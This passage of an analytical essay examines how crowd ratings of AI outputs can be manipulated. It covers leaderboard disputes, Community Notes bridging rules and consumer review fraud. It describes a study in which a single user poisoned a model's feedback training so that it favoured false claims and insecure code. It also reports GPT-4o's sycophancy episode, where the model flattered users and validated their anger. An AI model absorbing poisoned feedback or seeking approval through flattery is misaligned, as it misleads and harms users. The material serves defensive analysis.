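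The dispute over the share of open models is easier to settle. Singh and colleagues wrote that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, while Arena said open models made up 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues counted models with public weights separately, at 29.7%, and their two shares add up to 38.6%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test. Arena rightly objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and isn't the public leaderboard. But Arena later succeeded in training FLUX.2-dev on its own votes, which is strong evidence that access to votes helps developers win more of them. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS conference version kept the claims about private testing and biased scores.

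In April 2025, Meta's entry on the live site, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", turned out to be a version customised to win human approval. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made this clearer. The site published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the publicly released version of the model and tightened its rules. Voters may have judged the experimental version honestly and accurately, but anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model.

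### Feedback that enters training

A distorted leaderboard misleads its readers, but distorted feedback can change the model itself, including for users who never rate anything. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user with an ordinary account could change a model this way. The simulated user could write requests and rate the replies, but had no access to the training system. The user wrote requests that led the model to give a false or harmful reply part of the time, and approved that reply whenever it appeared.

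Hillel and colleagues then trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would probably have missed the attack.

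Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract the false claim. On leaderboards, by contrast, extra votes dilute an attack roughly in proportion.

The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answer. At the same scale, the false claims about the animal and the financial news mostly did not appear. They appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned. Code was the exception, as the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its programs. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

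They also describe the effects of a second training method as comparable, but its figures, 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended answers, are far lower. The experiments show changes in trained models, which goes further than recalculating a ranking. However, the researchers assembled the feedback themselves and used models with about seven billion parameters. They couldn't test commercial systems, whose developers may filter feedback or give it little weight.

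User feedback can distort a widely used model even without an attacker, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes in the update had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

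By OpenAI's account, its automated tests had looked good and the users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The episode shows that approval from a sample of users can't serve as a safety check on a model that has learned to seek approval. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

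Users may also reward a model for ignoring its safety rules. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied comments such as "Great job!" in two large collections of real conversations, from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a free chatbot service. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In Chatbot Arena, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get round the model's safeguards, with users giving praise to encourage the model to continue.

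This evidence comes from live use, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The differences in toxicity were small, and the AI model that identified the praise was only moderately accurate. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about equally common whether users had praised the model, complained or done neither. Most complaints were therefore about poor answers rather than refusals. But a developer who trains on all praise will also reward some harmful compliance, even if most of the praise is deserved.

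### What would differ for safety labels

None of these researchers attacked a collection of safety labels, so the likely effect has to be calculated. Unlike rankings, labels set by simple majority aren't affected by votes on other replies, so a manipulator can't use the indirect method that moved A past B. The disadvantage of labels is that each one usually rests on only three to five ratings.

Suppose 80% of honest raters would call a dangerous reply unsafe. A majority of five independent, honest raters would then call it unsafe 94% of the time. If two of the five are manipulators who always answer "safe", the other three must all answer "unsafe" to outvote them, which happens only 51% of the time. With three manipulators, the label would always be "safe". If two of 20 raters were manipulators, "unsafe" would still win a majority 98% of the time.

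Manipulators can easily get two accounts onto a chosen item if raters pick what they rate, as with thumbs-up buttons or an open reporting page. Random assignment makes this harder. If manipulators control 10% of a large pool, the chance that at least two of them are among an item's five raters is about 8%. They could still shift the overall results, which would be enough for a company that wanted its model to look safer. If they always called the dangerous reply "safe", each rating would have only a 72% chance of being "unsafe" (0.9 × 80%), and the chance that the majority misses the danger would rise from 6% to 14%.

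Such an attack would also be hard to detect, because honest raters often disagree and two "safe" ratings out of five look normal. An account that always favours one model may be easier to spot among thousands of votes. Hiding models' names also gives less protection than it does on a leaderboard, because manipulators who want more replies labelled "safe" don't need to know which model wrote them.

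An operator can have specialists recheck a sample of the crowd's labels for factual dangers. A toxicologist, for example, will notice if the crowd has rated a reply that suggests mixing vinegar and bleach as safe. Rechecking can't expose manipulated ratings of personal preferences, such as reactions to a joke about religion, because there is no correct label to compare them with. People who sincerely find the joke harmless would also leave the same pattern of votes as a coordinated group.

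Safety rankings built from pairwise votes would have the same weaknesses as the leaderboards, and probably fewer votes to offset them. Hays and colleagues' finding about pairs with 30 or fewer votes suggests that submitting extra entries would be more effective in these rankings, and luck would inflate the scores from private testing more. The risk is greatest when the labels are used to train a model. Hillel and colleagues' experiments suggest that about a hundred consistent ratings on one subject could be enough to affect the model, and a dataset of many thousands of labels may contain no more than that on any single danger.

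## What Community Notes shows about consensus between opposing groups

A large enough group of manipulators can win any majority vote. In the Community Notes programme on X (formerly Twitter), users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. This requirement, called a *bridging rule*, makes the number of approvals count for less. Twitter began testing the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions. The raters judge corrections rather than AI outputs, but X publishes its code and ratings, so researchers can examine how a bridging rule performs with more than a million raters.

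### How the rule works

A rater marks a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). In *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the Twitter staff who designed the rule model each rating as

rating = overall average + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A viewpoint is a position on a scale with zero in the middle. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without any data on whether raters are left-wing or right-wing. People who tend to approve the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. When raters approve a note from their own side, the match in viewpoints accounts for much of that approval, so it adds little to the note's helpfulness. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and it passes some further checks.

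Suppose the overall average is 0.2, every rater's leniency is 0, and raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. One side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0:

1 = 0.2 + helpfulness + note viewpoint

0 = 0.2 + helpfulness − note viewpoint

Adding the equations gives a helpfulness of 0.3, so the note fails. The number of raters on each side doesn't appear in the equations, so the note would fail even if the approving side made up 90% of the raters. With that split, the note would have passed Twitter's first rule, which accepted any note that at least 84% of raters called helpful. If both sides rate the note 1, its helpfulness is 0.8 and it passes.

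If everyone on one side approves a note, along with a share p of the other side, the note's helpfulness is 0.3 + p/2, so it passes once p reaches 20%.

The real system is stricter because most notes have few ratings. It penalises large values for helpfulness five times as heavily as large values for viewpoints, because Wojcik and colleagues thought publishing a bad note was worse than withholding a good one. In *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a study of how X selects notes, the penalty works like nine extra ratings that give the note no credit. A note whose helpfulness would eventually settle at 0.8 therefore needs nine real ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.5 needs 36.

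After a first round of scoring, the system also drops raters whose ratings matched fewer than about two-thirds of the verdicts, then scores the notes again. In the original data, this filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of the raters.

### Evidence that published notes help

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, showing some a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. Notes selected by the bridging rule made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. Twitter used this survey to choose between candidate rules, which tends to exaggerate the winning rule's effect. In the next survey the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included some notes that scored too low for publication.

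Democrats also found the bridging rule's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes from simpler rules, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

Twitter randomly withheld notes from some users on the live site, and those who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Random assignment makes this good evidence, though it comes from the company's own staff. Laprevotte cites later studies in which notes cut resharing by 45% to 62%. However, notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened, and another study Laprevotte cites found that the programme did little to reduce total engagement with misinformation.

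People also seem to trust notes more than plain warnings. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. People on both sides of politics trusted notes more than simple flags that marked a post as misleading. The researchers attribute this mainly to the explanation in the note rather than to greater trust in community fact-checkers. People might therefore trust a bare "unsafe" label no more than any other label, even if a bridging rule produced it.

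### Most notes never get a verdict

By late January 2025, users had written 1.85 million notes. X had rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% had the status "needs more ratings", according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Notes that appeared took 26 hours on average to do so.

Many of the 88% presumably deserved to stay hidden, so this is not an error rate. But Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that passed every main check except the 0.40 threshold, and found that a third had ratings that were good enough but too few in number. Waiting often doesn't help, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

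Political subjects are especially difficult. Two weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard reported that 93.1% of the false election claims it had found on X carried no note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). NewsGuard sells a rival service, and the figure doesn't show how often someone wrote a note that wasn't approved.

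Community Notes failed to correct a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers claimed that changing vote totals on the Associated Press website proved fraud, and the news agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that both people and AI programs submitted corrections, but none reached the required consensus. DiResta supports the consensus requirement because it can give corrections legitimacy among people who distrust official sources, but finds that even well-supported corrections often don't appear on intensely partisan subjects.

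### How honest and hostile raters block good notes

Nobody knows how helpful the notes on X truly are, so nobody can measure the system's errors directly. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes of known helpfulness, reproduced the uneven pattern of ratings on X, and ran X's published code on the simulated ratings.

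Even when every rater was honest, the code withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes across the conditions in the main results. (The paper's discussion puts the mildest condition at 30% to 40%.) The share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. But in a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the code withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. The notes in that test also varied less in helpfulness, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the main problem is missing ratings rather than the formula.

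Truong and colleagues then added hostile raters, who judged poor notes honestly but marked down helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system broke down and published only unhelpful notes. The collapse is sudden because the filter removes hostile raters only while they are few and disagree with most verdicts. Once there are enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings match the verdicts and the filter keeps them.

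Hostile raters could also target one side. When they made up about 20% of the pool, they suppressed all of that side's helpful notes and barely affected the other side's. A share of 5% to 19% was enough to suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

On X, 12% of raters would be about 138,000 people, but in a safety scheme with 200 raters it would be 24. An attack on a single note also needs far fewer people than an attack on the whole system. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it. The operator of a Telegram channel then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it "not helpful", and about a day later it lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center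 found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another.

### How fake accounts could imitate consensus

Manipulators can also try to get a poor note published. In a *fake-account attack*, one party controls many accounts that appear to belong to different people. Selvam and colleagues studied a version in which the accounts first build rating histories that place them on opposite sides, then all approve the same note. The model infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so it treats their approval as agreement between opponents.

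Using X's real ratings, the researchers calculated how many extra ratings would lift each recent note above the 0.40 threshold. Fewer than ten could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, assuming the accounts could take up any viewpoint found among real raters. The figure was 7.0% with the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts achieved. Notes close to the threshold were the most exposed. At most 1% of the lowest-scoring quarter could be lifted this way, and none of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful".

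The calculation also revealed that, because of a flaw in the formula, a "not helpful" rating can increase a note's helpfulness score. For each note, the model in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, with raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis, and the score depends on the line's height at the centre. If nearly all the raters are on one side, a low rating from someone further out on that side can tilt the line and raise it at the centre. Laprevotte shows that a favourable rating can likewise reduce the score. A bridging rule can therefore give raters a reason to misreport their opinions.

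Neither study tested X's complete system. Truong and colleagues used simulated people and focused mainly on the core model and its filter for unreliable raters. Selvam and colleagues left out X's checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and a check that recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. They also assumed that nobody else would respond, but publishing a note attracts new ratings, which may lead to a poor note being taken down again.

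Four of the seven people who wrote *Gaming Consensus* work on Community Notes for xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. They have an incentive to present the defences favourably, though they disclosed a weakness in their own product.

X has since added a defence based on this work. The site asks selected contributors to rate particular notes, recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number selected. The paper doesn't measure how well the defence works on the live site.

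### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed a way to publish more notes without lowering the 0.40 threshold. The method uses eight numbers to describe each note's support. It measures the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters with extreme viewpoints on each side. To qualify, a new note must have a minimum amount of support and do at least as well on all eight numbers as five notes that X has already published. No note that X rejected may equal or beat it on all eight, and it must still qualify after one more strongly opposed rating.

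Laprevotte replayed X's decisions on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The new method would have published 75.4% of the notes that X did and 35,945 others. When both published a note, the new method did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Contributors whom X had asked to rate notes at random called the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for X's published notes overall, so the extra coverage came with a small loss in quality. A replay can't show how earlier publication would have changed later ratings.

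In Laprevotte's simulated attacks on an approximate copy of X's core model, adding the new method made it harder for attackers to suppress notes but easier to get them published. One well-placed account could suppress 24.4% of published notes under the core model alone and 5.6% with the new method added. Five such accounts could get 4.0% of pending notes published under the core model alone and 17.7% with the new method added. This trade-off could be worthwhile for safety warnings if a false warning does much less harm than a missing one.

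### Which safety label should need consensus

An operator who applies a bridging rule to AI outputs has to decide which label, "unsafe" or "safe", requires agreement between the two sides. The table shows the simplified model's results for both labels, again with an overall average of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.40.

| Who calls the reply unsafe | Score for the label "unsafe" | Score for the label "safe" |
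|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Everyone on one side, nobody on the other | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5% of each side | −0.15 | 0.75 |

A reply that divides the two sides gets neither label. Community Notes displays no note in such cases, but a developer who treats every unlabelled reply as safe would discard one side's warning. The developer should instead mark the reply as disputed and have somebody review it.

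The rule gives good protection against a one-sided campaign for a "safe" label. If a company's supporters are all on one side and everyone else recognises the danger, the supporters can't raise the score above 0.3, however many of them vote. They may still be able to remove a warning, but if every honest rater calls the reply unsafe, they need more than four hostile ratings for each honest one on their own side. Real items rarely clear the threshold by such a wide margin. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, the median published note scores 0.416, barely above the threshold, which helps explain why one account could suppress so many notes.

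### Warnings that only one group recognises

The main objection to using a bridging rule for safety is that some harms fall on one group, whose members may be the only people to notice them. For example, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the lynching tree reply unsafe. If these groups were the two sides in the simplified model, the reply would score 0.33 and get no warning.

A smaller group's warning can score even lower. If the 5% in the table's last row are the people whom a reply insults, and they are spread evenly across both sides, their warning scores −0.15. Wojcik and colleagues' version of the system gave the verdict "not helpful" to anything scoring −0.08 or less, so it would have rejected the warning. If this happened often, those raters would match too few verdicts, and the filter would then remove them from the calculation.

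A warning supported by only one group may be mistaken or part of a campaign. That is a good reason to investigate it before publishing it, but disagreement between the groups doesn't show that the item is harmless. An operator can use a bridging rule to approve warnings quickly, since agreement between opponents is evidence of broad support, but should have another way to consider warnings that fail the rule.

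Written explanations can help when some raters know something the others don't. Suppose 30% of raters on each side recognise the danger in the bleach reply. A plain vote on whether the reply is unsafe would score only 0.1, but a note with a source could persuade the others. Copying X's formula without its notes would lose this benefit. Explanations will help less when raters disagree about values.

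### Whether safety disagreements lie on one axis

X's model represents each person's viewpoint with a single number. Adding a second number in 2022 reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. Selvam and colleagues say the single axis usually corresponds to political orientation, and warn that extra axes might capture differences in tone or humour, which don't need to be bridged. The essay *Community Notes by X* questions whether agreement between left and right is a good proxy for quality.

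Safety ratings probably need more than one axis, because raters also differ by world region and by combinations of ethnicity and gender. Truong and colleagues name race, gender, age and socioeconomic status as dimensions that one number may miss.

If the model uses the wrong axis, a bridging rule becomes little more than a majority vote. Suppose politics explains most disagreements in a dataset, so the model places raters on a left–right scale. For one reply, all the older raters answer "safe" and all the younger ones answer "unsafe". If 80% of the raters on each political side are older, the "safe" label scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and passes, because left and right agree and the model doesn't account for age.

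An operator can test for this by fitting the model with one, two and three axes and comparing how well each version predicts ratings that weren't used to fit it. An axis that improves predictions only slightly on average may still matter a great deal for a few items, so a small improvement isn't enough reason to dismiss it. The operator should also compare the verdicts with the ratings of groups it has reason to think a reply could harm, because the fitted axes may not represent those groups.

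### Whether raters should choose their items

X lets contributors rate any note they like, and most find notes while browsing, so people who follow an account are more likely to rate notes on its posts. Wojcik and colleagues also cite research in which contributors preferred to rate content from their political opponents. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the system became less accurate when honest raters mostly chose notes from their own side and more accurate when they mostly chose notes from the other side. Both habits generally made it easier for hostile raters to do damage.

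When raters choose what to rate, fake accounts can also gather on one item. Most schemes with paid raters can prevent this by assigning items at random. If those schemes have everyone rate some of the same items, they can also estimate each person's leniency and viewpoint more easily than Community Notes can, because it has only the ratings its volunteers choose to give.

Assigned raters may lack the relevant knowledge when few people have it. If one rater in 100 is a chemist, ten randomly chosen raters will include no chemist about 90% of the time. When people choose what to rate, a chemist who notices a dangerous reply can report it immediately. An operator can keep that advantage by letting anyone flag an item or write a warning, while basing the verdict on ratings from people it has assigned. X's new check partly does this. Volunteers' ratings still count, but the selected contributors'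 ratings can block publication.

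## What consumer review sites learned about biased and fake ratings

Most consumer review sites let people choose what to rate, as Community Notes does, and have had since the 1990s to find out what goes wrong. Their experience only partly applies to AI safety. Economists distinguish experience goods, such as hotel beds, whose quality buyers discover through use, from credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn. Medical advice from a chatbot is closer to a credence good, because someone who follows bad advice and falls ill may never connect the illness to the advice.

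### Who bothers to write a review

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. More than 70% of the ratings in each category were four or five stars. A typical chart looks like a J, with a tall column at five stars, a shorter one at one star and little in between. Hu and colleagues argue that this happens because people buy what they expect to like, so those who would dislike a product rarely review it, and because buyers with strong opinions are more likely to write a review than buyers who found the product ordinary.

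To test this, they asked 66 students to listen to one music CD and rate it, and 60 did. Only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, and the average was 3.12. On Amazon, nearly half of the same CD's ratings were five stars and 17% were one star, and the average was 3.54. One CD is weak evidence, and the students may have liked the singer less than his fans did. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and confirmed, partly through experiments and surveys, that people with extreme opinions review more.

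The two habits reinforce each other. Suppose 200 people would give a product an average rating of 3, but half of those who would dislike it never buy it.

| Stars | People who would give this rating | Buyers | Share of buyers who review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
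| Average rating | 3.00 | 3.24 | | 3.48 |

If all 200 people had bought the product, the same reviewing habits would have produced equal numbers of one-star and five-star reviews, and the average would still have been 3. The error in this example comes from selective buying, although selective reviewing doubles it.

Amazon now shows the full breakdown of ratings next to the average. Hu and colleagues found that a model using the spread of ratings, the two peaks in their distribution and the price predicted later sales better than the average did, which is some evidence that the breakdown is useful. But the breakdown still covers only people who wrote reviews. Many sites also email every buyer to ask for a review, which brings in more moderate opinions but none from people who never bought the product.

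Thumbs-up buttons on chatbots have the same weakness, because people who dislike a chatbot stop using it and those who stay choose which replies to rate. The ratings also don't reflect harms that users don't notice, so dangerous advice can be rated highly. Suppose 100 users receive dangerous advice and five realise it is dangerous. If all five press thumbs-down and 20 of the others press thumbs-up, the advice has 80% approval.

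### How one early vote changes the final score

Laboratory studies had already shown that people move towards each other's answers. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested for this on a working social news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no artificial vote.

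The fake upvote made a further positive rating 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. Users corrected the fake downvotes, so those had no lasting effect. The comments that received fake votes were chosen at random, so their quality can't explain the difference. In Taylor (2013), *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, one of the researchers calls this "path dependence", meaning that a final score depends partly on which votes came first.

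A similar experiment on Reddit gave a less reassuring result for downvotes. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes how Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger had a program pick the newest post every two minutes and upvote it, downvote it or leave it alone. Their paper reports that, across 93,019 posts, one upvote raised the final score by about 11% and one downvote lowered it by about 5%. But Reddit uses votes to decide how prominently to show a post, so an early vote changes how many people see the post as well as what they think of it.

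Reddit lets moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. This prevents readers from following the score when they vote, but the hidden votes can still affect a comment's position on the page.

A safety scheme loses less than a shop does by hiding its tally, because shoppers need the ratings to choose a product, while raters can judge a reply without them. If a scheme shows a running tally, each fake vote may lead honest raters to vote the same way. If raters followed the pattern in Muchnik's experiment, they would correct a planted "unsafe" vote but go along with a planted "safe" one, which is usually the more dangerous mistake. That pattern is unreliable, though, because it didn't hold on Reddit, and users in the experiment may have corrected downvotes out of sympathy for the commenter, which a chatbot is less likely to attract.

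### Retaliation and rising scores

On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) found that buyers then became more satisfied, especially with sellers who had scored poorly before, and that sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate. The paper concludes that the sellers who stayed treated buyers better, presumably because buyers could now complain safely.

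The change did not make eBay's public scores much more informative. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis found that the median seller had 100% positive feedback. They argue that unhappy buyers often leave no feedback, and that scores should take missing feedback into account. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one made 120 sales and the other 200. Both have 99% positive feedback, yet 82.5% of the first seller's sales received a positive rating, compared with only 49.5% of the second's. In an experiment, eBay gave sellers with a higher share of positively rated sales more prominence in search results, and buyers were more likely to return to the site.

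Scores can also rise without any threat of retaliation. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas and Horton studied an online marketplace where feedback scores had risen sharply. Raters were more satisfied, which explains part of the rise, but at least 35% to 45% of it came from raters applying lower standards. In their model, raters dislike giving feedback that will harm someone, and whether a rating is harmful depends on the ratings everyone else gives. Once most workers have five stars, four stars becomes a criticism, so a rater who would once have given four for decent work now gives five. That raises the average again and makes four stars look even worse. Athey and colleagues found that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 had a perfect rating.

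The marketplace then introduced a private feedback score. Raters were candid while it stayed private, but when the platform suddenly made it public, those scores began to inflate too. Confidential feedback therefore worked only while raters believed it couldn't hurt anyone. (A later version of the study, written with Joseph Golden, is titled *Reputation Inflation*.)

A chatbot can't retaliate against raters, and few of them will worry that a bad rating will harm it. Paid safety raters have more reason to fear their employer. If a labelling company withholds pay from raters who disagree with the majority, or its client is impatient to launch a model, raters may learn to answer "safe".

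Raters' standards can also drift. Suppose the share of replies that raters call safe rises from 80% to 90% in a year. The model may have improved, or the raters may have become more lenient. If new raters now call 85% of last year's replies safe, lower standards probably account for about half of the rise. Pairwise votes largely avoid this problem because a rater can pick the better of two replies without a fixed standard.

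### Fake reviews and proof of purchase

Anyone can review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepts reviews only from its own customers. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to estimate the effect of fake reviews without identifying any. They reasoned that the incentive to post fake reviews is strongest for an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels, and weakest for a branded chain hotel whose owner has many. The two sites attract different travellers, but that should affect all hotels in roughly the same way.

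Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor with those on Expedia, which checks that reviewers have booked. Hotels with a strong incentive to cheat had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, and their neighbours had more negative ones. Suppose, for illustration, that negative reviews are five percentage points more common on TripAdvisor than on Expedia for hotels next to a chain, but eight points more common for hotels next to an independent rival. The extra three points would suggest that the independent rivals are posting fakes. The findings are persuasive evidence that booking checks reduce fakes, but they don't show which reviews were fake or how many fakes Expedia still had.

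Booking.com similarly requires people to make a booking before they can leave a review, according to its page *Verified reviews from real guests*. A purchase check like this is better at preventing sabotage by rivals than self-promotion by owners. If a room costs $150 and the site takes 15%, a rival has to spend $150 to post a bad review, while the hotel's owner can book the room, post a good review and lose only the $22.50 commission.

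*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, gave it five stars and received a refund from the seller. Because the purchase was real, checking that the reviewer had bought the product did not expose the fake review. Average ratings rose during these campaigns. Afterwards they fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but often more than 100 days later, when the seller had already profited.

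Yelp has no record of most restaurant meals, so it relies on software to hide suspicious reviews. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Luca and Zervas report that the software had filtered about 16% of reviews of restaurants in Boston. It filtered more positive reviews of restaurants that had few reviews or recent bad ones, and more negative reviews of restaurants that faced more competition from similar independent restaurants. These results depend on Yelp's software, which may miss skilful fakes and hide some honest reviews. They still suggest looking first at new models, models whose scores have just dropped and models with close rivals when checking an AI leaderboard for fake ratings.

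AI ratings are much cheaper to fake, because a free chatbot account costs a manipulator almost nothing. Restricting votes to paying subscribers would help against outsiders, but it wouldn't deter an AI company from buying subscriptions to its own product, since the company would get back the fees it paid. A developer has one advantage over Yelp, which is that it can check its records to see whether an account received the reply it is rating. But the account's owner may have provoked that reply on purpose, as the simulated attacker did in Hillel's experiments.

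Proof of use also doesn't show that the user could judge the result. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought a case against the review platform Sitejabber for collecting ratings at checkout, before customers had received what they bought. Someone who reads the advice about vinegar and bleach and finds it helpful is likewise judging it before seeing what happens when it is followed. A shop can fix this by asking for ratings after delivery, but a safety scheme can't wait until raters have been harmed.

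### Review bombing

In a "review bombing", many people post hostile ratings in a short time, often over something other than the product's quality. Early in 2019, people review-bombed the film *Captain Marvel* on Rotten Tomatoes before it opened. The site stopped accepting audience comments on unreleased films. In May it began basing its main audience score on ratings from people whose ticket purchases it could confirm.

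These changes stop people from rating a film they couldn't have seen, and they make a mass campaign expensive. However, people buy tickets to films they expect to like, so the score now has the bias from selective buying that Hu and colleagues described. In the table of 200 people, restricting ratings to buyers raises the average from 3.00 to 3.24 even if every buyer responds. The equivalent for AI would be to accept ratings only from a chatbot's regular users, which would exclude both trolls and people who left because of a bad experience.

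Buyers can also organize review campaigns. The game store Steam accepts reviews only from people with the game in their account. In May 2024, players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews of *Helldivers 2* within days, after Sony announced that they would have to link a PlayStation account to keep playing. Sony withdrew the requirement. These players were acting together, but many were sincere, and prospective buyers could learn something true from their complaint.

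A sudden wave of "unsafe" ratings after a model update could also be genuine, because thousands of users may have run into the same new fault. The timing of the ratings isn't enough to tell this apart from an attack, so somebody has to read the replies.

### The US rule against fake reviews

Since October 2024, a US rule has given the FTC stronger powers against fake reviews. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists the rule's main prohibitions. Businesses may not write or buy fake reviews, reward people for expressing a particular opinion, hide reviewers' ties to the company, or suppress criticism while presenting the remaining reviews as representative. They also may not run supposedly independent review sites that cover their own products, or buy fake followers and likes.

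The FTC was slow to begin enforcing its Consumer Review Rule. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the letters mentioned reviews from people who had never used the product and payments to employees for soliciting five-star reviews from friends and family. By then the agency had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

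Enforcement against fake reviews picked up in 2026. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews by its own employees. TruHeight also allegedly offered free products for five-star reviews and used bots to post software-generated comments. The FTC later finalized its order against the company. In May the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service over fake reviews of home repair businesses that didn't exist.

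The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so 1,000 fake reviews could in theory cost a company $53 million. TruHeight's judgment was for $4 million, and the FTC suspended part of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay. Such penalties do little to deter a small business with few assets. These cases don't show whether fake reviews have become less common.

In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million, the largest settlement so far, over reviews it allegedly held back. According to the FTC's allegations, summarised in *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), Shein's system automatically approved four-star and five-star reviews that contained certain helpful words, but sent lower-rated reviews with the same words for extra screening, which delayed or blocked them. The FTC also alleged that Shein suppressed reviews from customers who had returned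 their purchases.

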